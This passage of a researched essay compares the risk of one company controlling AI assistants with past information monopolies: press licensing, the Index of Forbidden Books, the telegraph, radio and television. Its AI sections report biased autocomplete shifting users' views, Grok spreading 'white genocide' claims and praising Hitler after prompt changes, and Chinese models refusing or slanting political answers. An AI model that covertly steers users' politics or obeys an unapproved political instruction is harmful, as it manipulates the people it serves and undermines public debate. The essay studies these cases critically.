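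Participants who noticed the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, and those who said they knew more about AI were influenced slightly less. Both findings are correlations, since Fisher and colleagues could not randomly assign who noticed the bias or who knew more about AI.

In a later experiment, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, researchers gave people biased autocomplete suggestions as they wrote about contentious issues such as the death penalty. According to Scientific American, attitudes moved towards the AI's side even among people who did not use the suggestions. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference, and that most participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

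The third premise looks incomplete because detecting bias may not be enough to protect people. In these experiments, people's views shifted even when they had been told about the bias. A rival assistant might protect them better by arguing the other side than by revealing that the first assistant was biased.

### What happened with Grok

The clearest case of someone changing a widely used assistant's politics overnight is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each user's message. Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that the change, made at about 3:15 in the morning, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

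Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) adds that, according to xAI, the change bypassed its usual code review. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. xAI's statement did not name anyone. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that somebody deleted many of the replies and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

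xAI then promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's prompts, so that the public could review each change, as IT-Online reported. Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. This time xAI described an accident. In the company's account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) sets out, an update on the night of 7 July brought back a set of old instructions, and it stayed live for 16 hours. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes xAI as saying that the old code had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

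The two incidents support the second premise. A few lines of text changed what one system told people across a large social network, without any retraining. The incidents are much weaker evidence that owners steer their systems on purpose. If xAI's account is right, the May change was deliberate but the company had not approved it, and the July change was a mistake. Even so, anyone who could edit Grok's instructions could in practice control its politics.

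People also caught both changes quickly, because the replies were bizarre and Grok had posted them in public. A mild slant in private conversations would be much harder to notice. Publishing the prompt reveals only steering done in the prompt, and a developer can also steer through training or other software. Some developers publish a model specification, which at least gives outsiders a standard to test the model against.

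### Political refusals by Chinese models

Chinese law requires AI companies to steer their models' output politically. Rules that took effect in August 2023 prohibit output that incites subversion or harms the nation's image, among other things. Companies must pass a security assessment before they release a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model declined to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the models from outside China declined more than 3% of the time. Some answers were worse than a refusal, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo,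 the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

Censored training data could explain some of this, because a model learns little about events that censors have removed from the Chinese internet. If that were the only cause, the Chinese models should have done much better in English. They did refuse less often in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply less capable or more cautious overall. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the rules took effect, but it also came from an academic setting, which could equally explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but say their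 study cannot prove it.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the political pattern by changing one detail of a request at a time. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request about political activity in China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. Refusals also depended more on whether a request could help people organise than on whether it criticised the government. The models often refused to help with mobilisation even when it was peaceful and supported the government.

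This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors left up much harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Caution alone would be unlikely to produce such distinctions. The match isn't exact, since the models also refused some criticism that could not have organised anybody. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know whether regulation, training data or developers' choices produced the pattern. They also found the gap between China and other countries in open-weight models, so the restrictions may be built into the weights and affect users beyond the reach of Chinese regulators.

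Counting a model's refusals can overstate or understate political control over its answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that in some apparent refusals, the model is admitting that it doesn't know who a politician is. Canned messages and blocked requests are better evidence of a deliberate filter. A model can also answer fully and still take the state's side. In a test described in *DeepSeek for healthcare*, DeepSeek defended the suppression of parents who had protested over lead poisoning in Shaanxi, and justified restrictions on press coverage as a way to prevent "unnecessary social panic".

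### Do models share their makers' politics?

Models can also show slant in ways less visible than refusals. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, from activists to generals, in up to six languages. They then gave each description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positive the description was. This method avoids asking models directly for their opinions, which tends to produce erratic answers.

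The results differed by region. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models working in Chinese mostly favoured Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to figures associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty. In China, Baidu's model favoured state planning more than Alibaba's did.

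The study's title overstates its findings, because Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' own beliefs or try to identify what caused the differences. Their comparison also dates from late 2024, and every company in it has since replaced its models.

Much political slant is probably a side effect of the text that models learn from and the people who rate their answers. Musk has cited the training text as a reason for left-wing answers, complaining that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing material and much less from the right (Maginative, 2025). In *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and found that most scored left of centre, including models from competing companies. He also tested five base models, which lack the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. They showed no such lean, but their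 answers were too incoherent for him to say at which stage of training the lean arises.

Rozado then showed that a modest amount of politically selected training data could move a model to a chosen point on the political spectrum. This makes it harder to distinguish an unintended slant from deliberate steering. A developer that has never looked for a slant has not manipulated anyone, but once it knows about the slant and could easily change it, leaving it in place is also a decision. On Pettit's account, how a slant arose matters less than who has the power to change it, and under a single controller that would be one company or government.

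The evidence for deliberate steering is therefore strong for Chinese models, where the law requires it and the refusals fit the state's priorities. It is weaker for American developers' models, because their differences in political leaning are well documented but little is known about the causes.

### What a good assistant could add

People have always formed their opinions partly by relying on others, including newspapers with owners, salespeople on commission and relatives with strong views. A capable assistant could reduce some of that reliance. A tenant could learn that a clause in her lease is unenforceable, and an immigrant could deal with a tax office in a language he barely speaks. Both would have options they previously lacked or did not know about.

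By Carter and Kramer's measure, an assistant like this might leave people freer overall even if one company supplied it to everyone, provided the company was unlikely to interfere. Under Pettit's theory, the extra options could not offset the company's domination, because people would have them only at its discretion. The possible gain in freedom is probably the strongest objection to the autonomy argument, since many people would accept some dependence in exchange for far more options. But they would be taking a risk, because they could not easily reverse that choice if the controller changed.

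Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could also help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer opponents, if it became cheap and widely available. It might leave citizens better informed too, depending on how its accuracy compares with that of the advocacy it replaces. Cheap AI persuasion already seems possible, judging by the small open-weight model in the 2025 experiments.

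People can also detect bias in an assistant by comparing it with its competitors. Pan and Xu could tell that the Chinese models' refusals were unusual because other models answered the same questions, and Buyl and colleagues measured each model's leanings relative to the others. Buyl and colleagues recommend that regulators try to prevent monopolies and small closed groups of suppliers. They are wary of requiring models to be neutral, because governments could abuse the power to define neutrality.

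Competition does not expose a slant that all the competitors share. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues with thousands of realistic writing requests, and on a subset of 20 issues all the models it tested leaned the same way. A user who compared their answers on those issues might have taken the agreement for truth. Even with several assistants on the market, switching can also be hard if the current one stores years of a person's correspondence and preferences.

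Under a monopoly on the best AI, however, people might still have something to compare it with. Anyone who had kept an older open-weight model could put the same question to both. The weaker model might well find the nurse's eleventh vacancy, because this takes independence more than intelligence. It would be much less useful for checking a medical or economic argument that neither it nor its user could follow.

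## What happened when guilds, churches and rulers controlled printing?

One London guild controlled most printing in England from 1557 to 1695, with a few interruptions, while officials of the Crown, the church or Parliament decided what its members could print. This monopoly was one of the longest on record over information. On the continent, Catholic authorities issued lists of forbidden books, and economists have recently measured how well those lists worked.

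### The bargain between Crown and guild

In 1557, Queen Mary and her husband Philip granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London's printers, bookbinders and booksellers. From then on, only its members and people with special permission from the Crown could legally print in England. The Company's officers could search any printer's or bookseller's premises and seize illegal books.

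The Crown wanted to suppress heretical and seditious books but had few officials to find them. The leading stationers wanted to stop rivals from reprinting their titles, and as officers of the Company they could look for pirated and forbidden books in the same search.

England also had prior licensing, which meant that an authority had to approve a text before anyone could publish it. A bookseller took a manuscript to an official licenser, often a clergyman, and then paid to enter the title in the Company's register. This gave him, not the author, the sole right to print the book. The right never expired, and he could sell it or leave it to his heirs. The Crown also granted patents on whole classes of books, such as Bibles, law books and almanacs, and a few wealthy printers held the most valuable patents.

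Star Chamber, a royal court that sat without a jury, tightened the rules on printing in 1586 and 1637. Parliament later kept much of the system.

| Year | Measure | Who could print | Who approved books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1557 | Royal charter | Company members and holders of royal patents | Not covered by the charter |
| 1586 | Star Chamber decree | London printers and one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, with a freeze on new presses | The archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London, with judges for law books |
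| 1637 | Star Chamber decree | 20 master printers in London, plus the royal printers and the universities | Church and state officials, divided by subject |
| 1643 | Ordinance of Parliament | Much as before, with the Company's powers restored | Licensers chosen by Parliament |
| 1662 | Licensing Act | No new master printers until the number fell to 20 | Church and state officials, divided by subject |
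| 1710 | Statute of Anne | Anyone, subject to copyright | Nobody |

Printers without patents had little to gain from this arrangement, and some rebelled. In the early 1580s John Wolfe openly reprinted books that only patent holders could legally print, and went to prison for it. The Company eventually admitted him, and he later helped it hunt down illegal presses.

Offenders could lose their books and presses, pay a fine or go to prison, but some suffered far worse. The government executed William Carter in 1584 for printing a Catholic book. In 1637 Star Chamber ordered that three Puritan writers, William Prynne, Henry Burton and John Bastwick, have their ears cut off for attacking the bishops in print. A year later it had John Lilburne whipped through London for helping to bring banned books from Holland. Charles II's government executed the printer John Twyn in 1664 over a book that justified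 rebellion. Prosecutors charged Carter and Twyn with treason, so ending licensing would not have protected them.

### Milton's case against licensing

Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641, during its conflict with Charles I, and the partnership between Crown and guild collapsed. Pamphlets on religion and government multiplied. The Stationers' Company asked Parliament to bring back regulation, and Parliament did so in 1643 under its own authority. In August 1644 the Company petitioned for stricter enforcement and named the poet John Milton as an offender (Rose, 2009, *The Public Sphere and the Emergence of Copyright*). Three months later Milton replied with *Areopagitica*, an unlicensed pamphlet addressed to Parliament.

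Milton argued that people cannot learn to choose good ideas without meeting bad ones. He thought that truth would win in open argument, and that the disagreement officials thought dangerous was often part of the search for knowledge. Licensing gave a few fallible censors the power to suppress a true idea before anyone else could judge it. It also humiliated authors, who had to appear in print like children with a guardian. He also expected licensing to fail, because illegal pamphlets circulated anyway and bad ideas could spread without books.

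He also claimed that the 1643 ordinance was partly the result of the "fraud of some old patentees and monopolizers in the trade of bookselling". In his account, these men had appealed to public order to regain control over their competitors. He accepted a stationer's right to his own titles, but wrote that truth should not be "monopolised" like other goods.

The Company had a financial interest in licensing, but Rose thinks more than deceit was involved. Its leaders saw themselves as guardians of good order. Henry Parker, who wrote on their behalf in 1643, wanted the press to spread "wholesome knowledge" and praised Catholic countries for regulating it strictly. A monopolist can sincerely believe that a rule that makes him money also serves the public, and his sincerity makes his argument harder for legislators to assess.

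Milton's tolerance had limits. He accepted that the authorities could suppress a harmful book after publication, and he opposed extending toleration to Catholicism. In the early 1650s he even served as licenser of a government newspaper.

### Why Parliament let licensing lapse

*Areopagitica* did not persuade Parliament. Licensing continued in various forms, and after the monarchy returned, Parliament gave it a new legal basis with the Licensing Act of 1662. The Act lapsed in 1679, came back in 1685 and expired for good on 3 May 1695.

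Rose gives three reasons for the resistance to renewing the Licensing Act: anger at the great booksellers' monopolies, fear of a licenser who favoured one political party, and arguments like Milton's about authors and the free movement of ideas. The philosopher John Locke complained in 1693 about monopolies held by "ignorant and lazy stationers", partly because scholars had to pay high prices for better editions of the classics printed abroad. The historian Thomas Macaulay later noted that the House of Commons' official list of objections covered practical abuses, such as the damage to trade and the searching of houses, but not whether a free press was good in principle. Practical grievances like these gave many people who cared little about free speech a reason to oppose the guild.

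When licensing ended, London had one newspaper, the official *Gazette*. Five more appeared by the end of the month, and within a decade there were at least nine. By 1704 they sold about 44,000 copies a week, and by 1711 probably around 70,000. This growth also had other causes. Political parties were forming, elections had become more frequent, and coffee houses gave people somewhere to read and argue about the news.

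The Company and the Church of England tried to restore the old controls. Ronan Deazley, a historian of copyright whom Rose cites, counted twelve failed attempts at new press legislation between 1695 and 1704. The Company eventually settled for the Statute of Anne, which gave copyright first to the author for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive. Books already in print got 21 years, after which anyone could print them. The statute contained no rules about what people could publish. The government could still punish printers after publication, and in 1719 it hanged 18-year-old John Matthews for printing a treasonable pamphlet.

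### The Index of Forbidden Books

Catholic authorities faced a harder problem because they wanted to control ideas across many states. The University of Paris issued the first formal list of forbidden books in 1544. Other universities, cities and inquisitions (church or state courts that dealt with heresy) followed. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. It condemned about 1,000 works, more than half of which contained nothing against religion but were by writers who had left the Catholic faith. A revised Index in 1564 added general rules for censors.

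The lists affected about 6,311 editions by 1,354 printers in 193 cities between 1544 and 1596, according to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *Books, Readers, Printers*. As in England, some printers gained from the controls. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp had a licence to print approved Catholic texts, and the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation* credits him with more than forty editions of one prayer book.

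### Did the Index stop forbidden authors?

*Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2021) matched the authors on these lists to a catalogue of 709,986 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. Listed authors had written 95,939 of those editions, or 13.5%.

A simple count of forbidden books before and after a list would be misleading, because readers lose interest in older authors anyway. The researchers therefore compared two changes:

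effect = (change for listed authors) − (change for unlisted authors)

The study measured how likely an author was to be printed in a given city in a given decade. It covered cities within 500 km of the place that issued the list, over the three decades before and after the list came out. The chances are low because most authors were never printed in most cities.

| List | Listed authors' chance before | Estimated fall (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
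|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1544 | 2.3% | 1.5 | yes |
| Louvain, 1546 | 2.6% | 1.3 | yes |
| Venice, 1549 | 1.9% | 1.4 | yes |
| Rome, 1559 | 0.5% | 0.5 | only at the 10% level |
| Antwerp, 1569 | 1.7% | 0.4 | no |
| Parma, 1580 | 1.1% | 0.6 | yes |
| Munich, 1582 | 1.3% | 0.3 | no |

The Paris list cut a forbidden author's chance of appearing in print by about two-thirds. The estimated effects in Spain and Portugal were tiny. In Spain the Inquisition had been prosecuting authors and printers for decades, so there was little forbidden printing left to reduce.

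The method works only if listed and unlisted authors followed similar trends beforehand. Becker and colleagues found that they mostly did, except before the Roman Index. The Venetian estimate is also hard to interpret. Venice never enforced its 1549 list, but it did enforce the Roman Index of 1559, which falls within the three decades the estimate covers. The Roman Index may therefore have caused most of the fall.

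The early lists from Paris and Venice reduced the printing of Protestant reformers about as much as that of other forbidden authors. The later lists from Rome and Parma still reduced the printing of other forbidden authors, but had no clear effect on the reformers, who by then had secure places to publish.

Censorship may also have driven talented people away. Becker and colleagues used a German biographical dictionary to find where famous people were born and died, treating the place of death as a sign of where they had worked. Across 129 cities of the Holy Roman Empire, a city that printed 100 more forbidden editions in a decade gained about 0.2 more famous immigrants, after accounting for how many books it printed overall. The correlation is small and may not be causal, since a city that became more tolerant, or whose university grew, might have attracted both scholars and forbidden books.

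### What censorship did to Venice's printers

Venice was the centre of Italian printing, and until the 1540s its government largely ignored the pope's demands for censorship. In 1547 Henry VIII of England died and Emperor Charles V defeated the German Protestant princes. Venice then needed Catholic allies, so it set up its own tribunal for heresy. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2021) uses this change to study the city's 27 main family printing firms.

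Eighteen firms were classed as exposed, based on the share of each firm's books from before 1547 that later appeared on a list. Firms could not easily have foreseen the change in foreign policy, so they probably had not already adjusted their output. For the first twelve years, the two groups did not clearly differ. Then Venice enforced the Roman Index of 1559, and the exposed firms fell behind.

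The nine other firms published an average of 9.8 new editions a year after 1559. Exposed firms had previously published 3.3 more a year than that group, so they would have published 13.1 if the gap had held. They fell short of that by about 6.7, or 51%.

Some of the business that the exposed firms lost went to their rivals. The researchers compared both groups with German and Swiss printers beyond the reach of the Index, and found that about half the gap came from a real decline among exposed firms and about half from growth at the less exposed ones. The three largest firms in the decade before the tribunal, Bindoni, Scoto and Nicolini, were all exposed. By 1578–87 three less exposed firms, Giunta, Gardane and Rampazetto, led the market.

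Forbidden titles had made up only about 3% of the exposed firms' earlier output, so the loss of those titles alone can't explain such a large fall. The firms also became more reluctant to publish living authors, even those not on any list, and they published less literature in Italian. The rules encouraged this caution, because the 1564 Index banned obscene books without defining obscenity, and a book that needed corrections could wait months or years for approval.

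The study's main weakness is its small number of firms. The researchers also found no significant effect when they used each firm's exact share of forbidden books instead of dividing the firms into two groups, so the result depends on that division. They think being a target at all mattered more than how many forbidden books a firm had printed. This is plausible, because an inquisitor could arrest or excommunicate a printer over one title.

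A similar caution may have affected what scholars chose to write. In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750. They built a model in which scholars choose between work that the church accepts and work that it might ban. The model implies that censorship reduced the average scholar's publications by 43%, according to a summary by the Stockholm School of Economics, and that about half the loss came from scholars moving to safer work. The 43% figure depends on the model's account of what scholars would have done without censorship.

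### Competition among printers

The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were significantly more likely to accept the Protestant Reformation. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold used data on printing in European cities from 1454 to 1600 to examine whether it also mattered if a city had several competing printers rather than a monopoly. They found that competition predicted what printers published, and that cities that printed more Protestant material were more likely to change their institutions.

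Cause and effect could run the other way, since a town full of eager Protestants would also have attracted more printers. Dittmar and Seabold therefore looked at printers' deaths, which have little to do with a town's religious opinions but can weaken an established firm and give newcomers an opening. They report that the link between competition and content remained when they used these deaths to test it. A related study, *New media, competition and growth*, covers more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities. It found that a firm's output fell sharply when its owner-manager died, but its city gained new firms, lasting competition and higher total output.

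This suggests that a ruler who limited the number of presses could change what people read without banning any books. A printer with a secure monopoly had less reason to risk publishing a controversial preacher than a printer who had to find new customers.

### Did the Ottoman sultans ban printing?

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz found only very weak evidence that the sultans banned printing. Histories of technology often say that Bayezid II banned it in the 1480s on pain of death and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, which would be the most extreme case of a ruler suppressing the press. The story comes from European writers, including the French traveller André Thevet, who wrote about a century after the first supposed decree. Nobody has produced the text of either decree.

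Other evidence counts against a general Ottoman ban on printing. Jewish refugees from Spain printed a Hebrew book in Constantinople in 1493, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. In 1588 Murad III protected European merchants who imported printed books in Arabic script.

Muslims in the empire did take up printing late. Ibrahim Müteferrika opened the first Ottoman Turkish press in Constantinople in the 1720s, with the sultan's permission and on condition that he did not print religious works. His request for permission doesn't prove an earlier ban, since people starting a costly new business often sought a ruler's support. Scribes already supplied a large market for manuscripts, which many readers may have preferred to printed books. Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin suggested in 2012 that rulers were also wary of mass printing because it could have weakened the religious scholars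 they relied on for legitimacy. The Ottoman case is therefore poor evidence of what a ban does, though official restrictions may have contributed to the delay.

### Printing and the witch trials

Freer printing also spread dangerous falsehoods. In 1486 the German inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "The Hammer of Witches", which described a conspiracy of witches and explained how to question and convict them. Printers issued many editions over the next two centuries, and European courts executed roughly 45,000 people for witchcraft.

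In *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (2024), Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao compared the dates of witch trials in 553 cities with the publication of witch-hunting manuals. A city was more likely to begin trials after a manual had appeared nearby, and also after neighbouring cities had held trials. The manuals gave judges a theory and a procedure, and judges learned how to use both from the neighbouring cities.

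Printing cannot fully explain the witch trials, because the worst period began about 75 years after Kramer's book. Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ's *Witch Trials* (2018) instead emphasises competition between the Catholic and Protestant churches, which prosecuted witches partly to show that they could protect people from evil. The two accounts are compatible, since rival churches could have used the same manuals.

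The witch trials are a strong objection to Milton's confidence that truth wins in open argument, at least within a lifetime, but a weaker argument for censorship. Kramer published his book with a papal decree supporting the prosecution of witches and what he presented as an endorsement by Cologne theologians. A licenser who shared those beliefs would have approved the book and might have blocked a sceptic's reply.

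### What limited these monopolies

Censors had much less power outside their own territory. The Paris list reduced a forbidden author's chance of appearing in print by 2.1 percentage points inside France and by 1.3 points in nearby cities outside it. The Munich list cut the chance by 1.2 points within Bavaria and had no clear effect elsewhere. Becker and colleagues also cite older research showing that Parisian censorship moved business to Lyon, where the Paris theologians could not easily enforce their rules, and to Holland.

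Authors could also get around bans by publishing abroad. The Roman Inquisition convicted Galileo in 1633 and banned his books, but a Dutch firm published his *Two New Sciences* in Leiden five years later. Smugglers carried such books back to the places that had banned them. Long before the Stationers' charter, merchants brought William Tyndale's English New Testament into England from presses in Germany, and the bishop of London resorted to burning the copies he could find.

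Censors also struggled to keep up with the number of books. According to The New York Review of Books, by the end of the sixteenth century they were copying titles from the Frankfurt book fair's catalogue into the Index without reading the books. The church let some scholars read forbidden works, so copies survived even where printing had stopped.

The authorities often disagreed with one another. Venice withdrew its 1549 and 1554 lists of banned books, the first after strong opposition from its printers. In the 1590s it bargained with Rome over how far local clergy could ban books, and in the seventeenth century forbidden titles began to circulate there again. The Holy Roman Empire had so many rulers that no censor could control all its presses. Printers in Erfurt, a Catholic city, had produced 52 editions of Luther's works by 1556. In England, control of the press broke down in 1641 because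 king and Parliament were fighting over who should govern.

Spain had fewer of these divisions. The monarchy and the Inquisition worked together, and the Inquisition insisted on making its own lists of banned books instead of simply accepting Rome's. Expensive paper and a young printing industry also discouraged Spanish printers from taking risks. They never published more than one of the ten leading Protestant authors in any five-year period.

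## What happened when a few controlled the telegraph, radio and television?

A banned author could have books printed abroad and smuggled home, but news sent by telegraph had to go through whoever owned the wires. In the United States, Western Union owned most of them from 1866, when it absorbed its last two large rivals.

The main supplier of news over those wires was the Associated Press (AP), an alliance of newspapers that shared the cost of reporting. It began in the 1840s with a few New York dailies, which later exchanged reports with regional groups such as the Western Associated Press. In the late 1860s, the press associations signed contracts with Western Union, which agreed to give them discounted rates and stay out of the news business. In return, their newspapers promised to use only Western Union's lines and not to support competing telegraph companies.

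A new telegraph company therefore had little chance of carrying the main national news report, and a new news service had to pay more to send its stories. Member newspapers could also keep local competitors out of the association, so a new paper in a member's city might have no affordable source of national news.

In Britain, newspapers' complaints about the private telegraph companies helped persuade Parliament to nationalise the lines, and the Post Office took them over in 1870. American reformers wanted the same, but Congress debated the idea for decades without adopting it in peacetime. In 1910 Congress made telegraph companies common carriers, which had to serve all customers at reasonable rates. The rule didn't apply to the Associated Press, which could still choose its members.

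### The election of 1876

The presidential election of 1876, between the Republican Rutherford Hayes and the Democrat Samuel Tilden, is the usual example of this alliance's political power. William Henry Smith, who ran the Western Associated Press, was a friend of Hayes, and their letters show that he worked for Hayes's nomination and advised him during the campaign. Democrats complained of slanted reports from the "Hayesociated Press". After the election Hayes gave Smith a well-paid federal post in Chicago.

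Western Union also held copies of politicians' private messages. Congressional committees demanded them during the dispute over the 1876 presidential election, and the company handed over roughly 30,000 telegrams. Several hundred coded Democratic messages later reached the Republican *New York Tribune*, which published them in 1878. They showed Tilden's allies discussing bribes for election officials in Florida and South Carolina. Democrats suspected that Republicans had destroyed incriminating messages of their own.

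Other claims are harder to establish, such as legal scholar Tim Wu's in *The Master Switch* (2010) that Western Union secretly let Hayes's side see Democratic telegrams while the result was still in doubt. It is also uncertain whether any of this made Hayes president. Tilden won about 250,000 more votes, and Hayes took office only because a commission voted eight to seven to give him all 20 disputed electoral votes. The official margin in South Carolina was 889 votes, so even a small influence on voters could have mattered, but nobody has found a way to measure it.

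### German radio before and after Hitler's appointment

The influence of broadcasting is easier to measure, because a signal reaches some places and misses others. Economists look for differences in reception that have little to do with local politics, such as those caused by a hill that blocks a transmitter. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would be misleading, because people choose stations they already agree with.

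In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used differences in radio access across Germany to estimate how broadcasts affected support for the Nazis. Under the democratic Weimar Republic, the government broadcast political news that favoured it, and Nazi support grew more slowly where people could receive these broadcasts. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations campaigned for him before the March election. In an earlier version of the study, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues found that the new broadcasts fully reversed radio's negative effect on the Nazi vote within a month.

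Franz von Papen's government placed Germany's radio stations under central state control in 1932, so the Nazis inherited that control when they took power.

Later broadcasts helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and had the opposite effect where antisemitism had been weak. The main doubt is about the election of March 1933, because Nazi violence and arrests of opponents also increased in those weeks. If they were worse in areas with good reception, intimidation could explain some of radio's apparent effect.

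### Hate radio in Rwanda

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station that Hutu extremists had founded the year before, called for the killing and sometimes told listeners where to find particular victims.

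Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the violence RTLM caused. He used the positions of its two transmitters and a detailed terrain map to calculate what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive the station. He then compared villages within the same commune, a larger district, after adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception came mostly from hills that blocked the signal. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 509,000 nationwide.

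Where RTLM's coverage was one standard deviation higher, participation in the genocide was 12% to 13% higher. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to the station. RTLM seems to have drawn people into the militias largely by word of mouth. He estimates that it added 6,000 militia members in villages that could hear it and 16,000 more through the influence of neighbouring villages. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect on violence.

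The political scientist Scott Straus disputes the popular view that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he calls the station a textbook case of how people think hate speech leads to violence. He interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that local people had recruited most of them face to face. The most extreme broadcasts also came after most of the killing. Straus does accept that radio influenced some people, especially the most committed killers.

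Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that receiving a signal is different from listening. Danning, who then worked for an American free-speech organisation, notes that people in the region carried radios to the fields and gathered where reception was good. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop and came down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also tested Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and found that it correctly identified which of two villages had more participants 64.4% of the time with the reception data and 64.5% without it.

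That test weakens confidence in the estimate, but radio could have caused a tenth of the violence and still added little to a prediction of it. People listening outside their own villages would also make villages with good and bad reception more alike, which would tend to hide an effect of radio. Another study that Danning cites compared whole communes and found no link between RTLM's coverage and killing, but that comparison leaves out the differences between neighbouring villages that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on. RTLM probably increased the violence, though 10% is a rough figure.

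### Television in Russia and Italy

In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and its signal reached about three-quarters of the population. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compares places with and without the signal, and argues that which places received it was close to random after adjusting for local characteristics. It estimates that NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points.

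Transmitters tend to serve cities first, and the adjustments may not capture every difference between the places. A separate survey reduces this concern. In a 2009 version of the paper, Enikolopov and colleagues report that NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had stated the same voting intentions a month earlier. The effect was smaller for people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news.

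NTV was independent of the government but not neutral. Its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, favoured one of the opposition parties. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel, so the government no longer faced a critical national broadcaster.

In the early 1980s, Silvio Berlusconi built a private television network in Italy that at first carried hardly any political news. It reached some towns several years before others, and *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, uses these differences to measure the network's effect on voting. Early access raised the vote for Berlusconi's party by about one percentage point in 1994, when he first ran for office, and the effect lasted for five elections. It was strongest among the very young and the old, who had watched the most television.

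The early channels showed entertainment and no news, so propaganda cannot explain the result. The researchers suggest that people who grew up with light entertainment did worse on tests of reasoning, took less interest in civic life and found Berlusconi's simple rhetoric more appealing. That explanation is less certain than the effect on voting, because viewers may also have grown fond of the channels and their owner.

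### What a Peruvian spy chief paid for silence

Peru in the 1990s had elections, courts, opposition parties and several private television channels. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed people in all of them. He kept signed receipts and filmed many of the payments, which gave him evidence against anyone who might turn on him. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records to compare the prices he paid from 1998 to 2000, when he was trying to get Fujimori a third term.

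| Who he bribed | Usual monthly bribe | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000–$10,000 | about $250,000, including lower judges | three of the five on the Supreme Court |
| Politicians | $5,000–$20,000 | under $300,000 | ten more members of Congress for a majority |
| Television owners | $500,000–$1.5 million at the biggest channels | over $3 million | all the widely watched channels |

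The total for the judges is partly a guess, because many of their receipts are missing. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, cost about five times as much as all the politicians combined.

The owners of Channel 2 signed a contract that paid them half a million dollars a month. In return, they let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and promised to show nothing about candidates or political issues without his written approval. Newspapers were cheaper, with one tabloid charging $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

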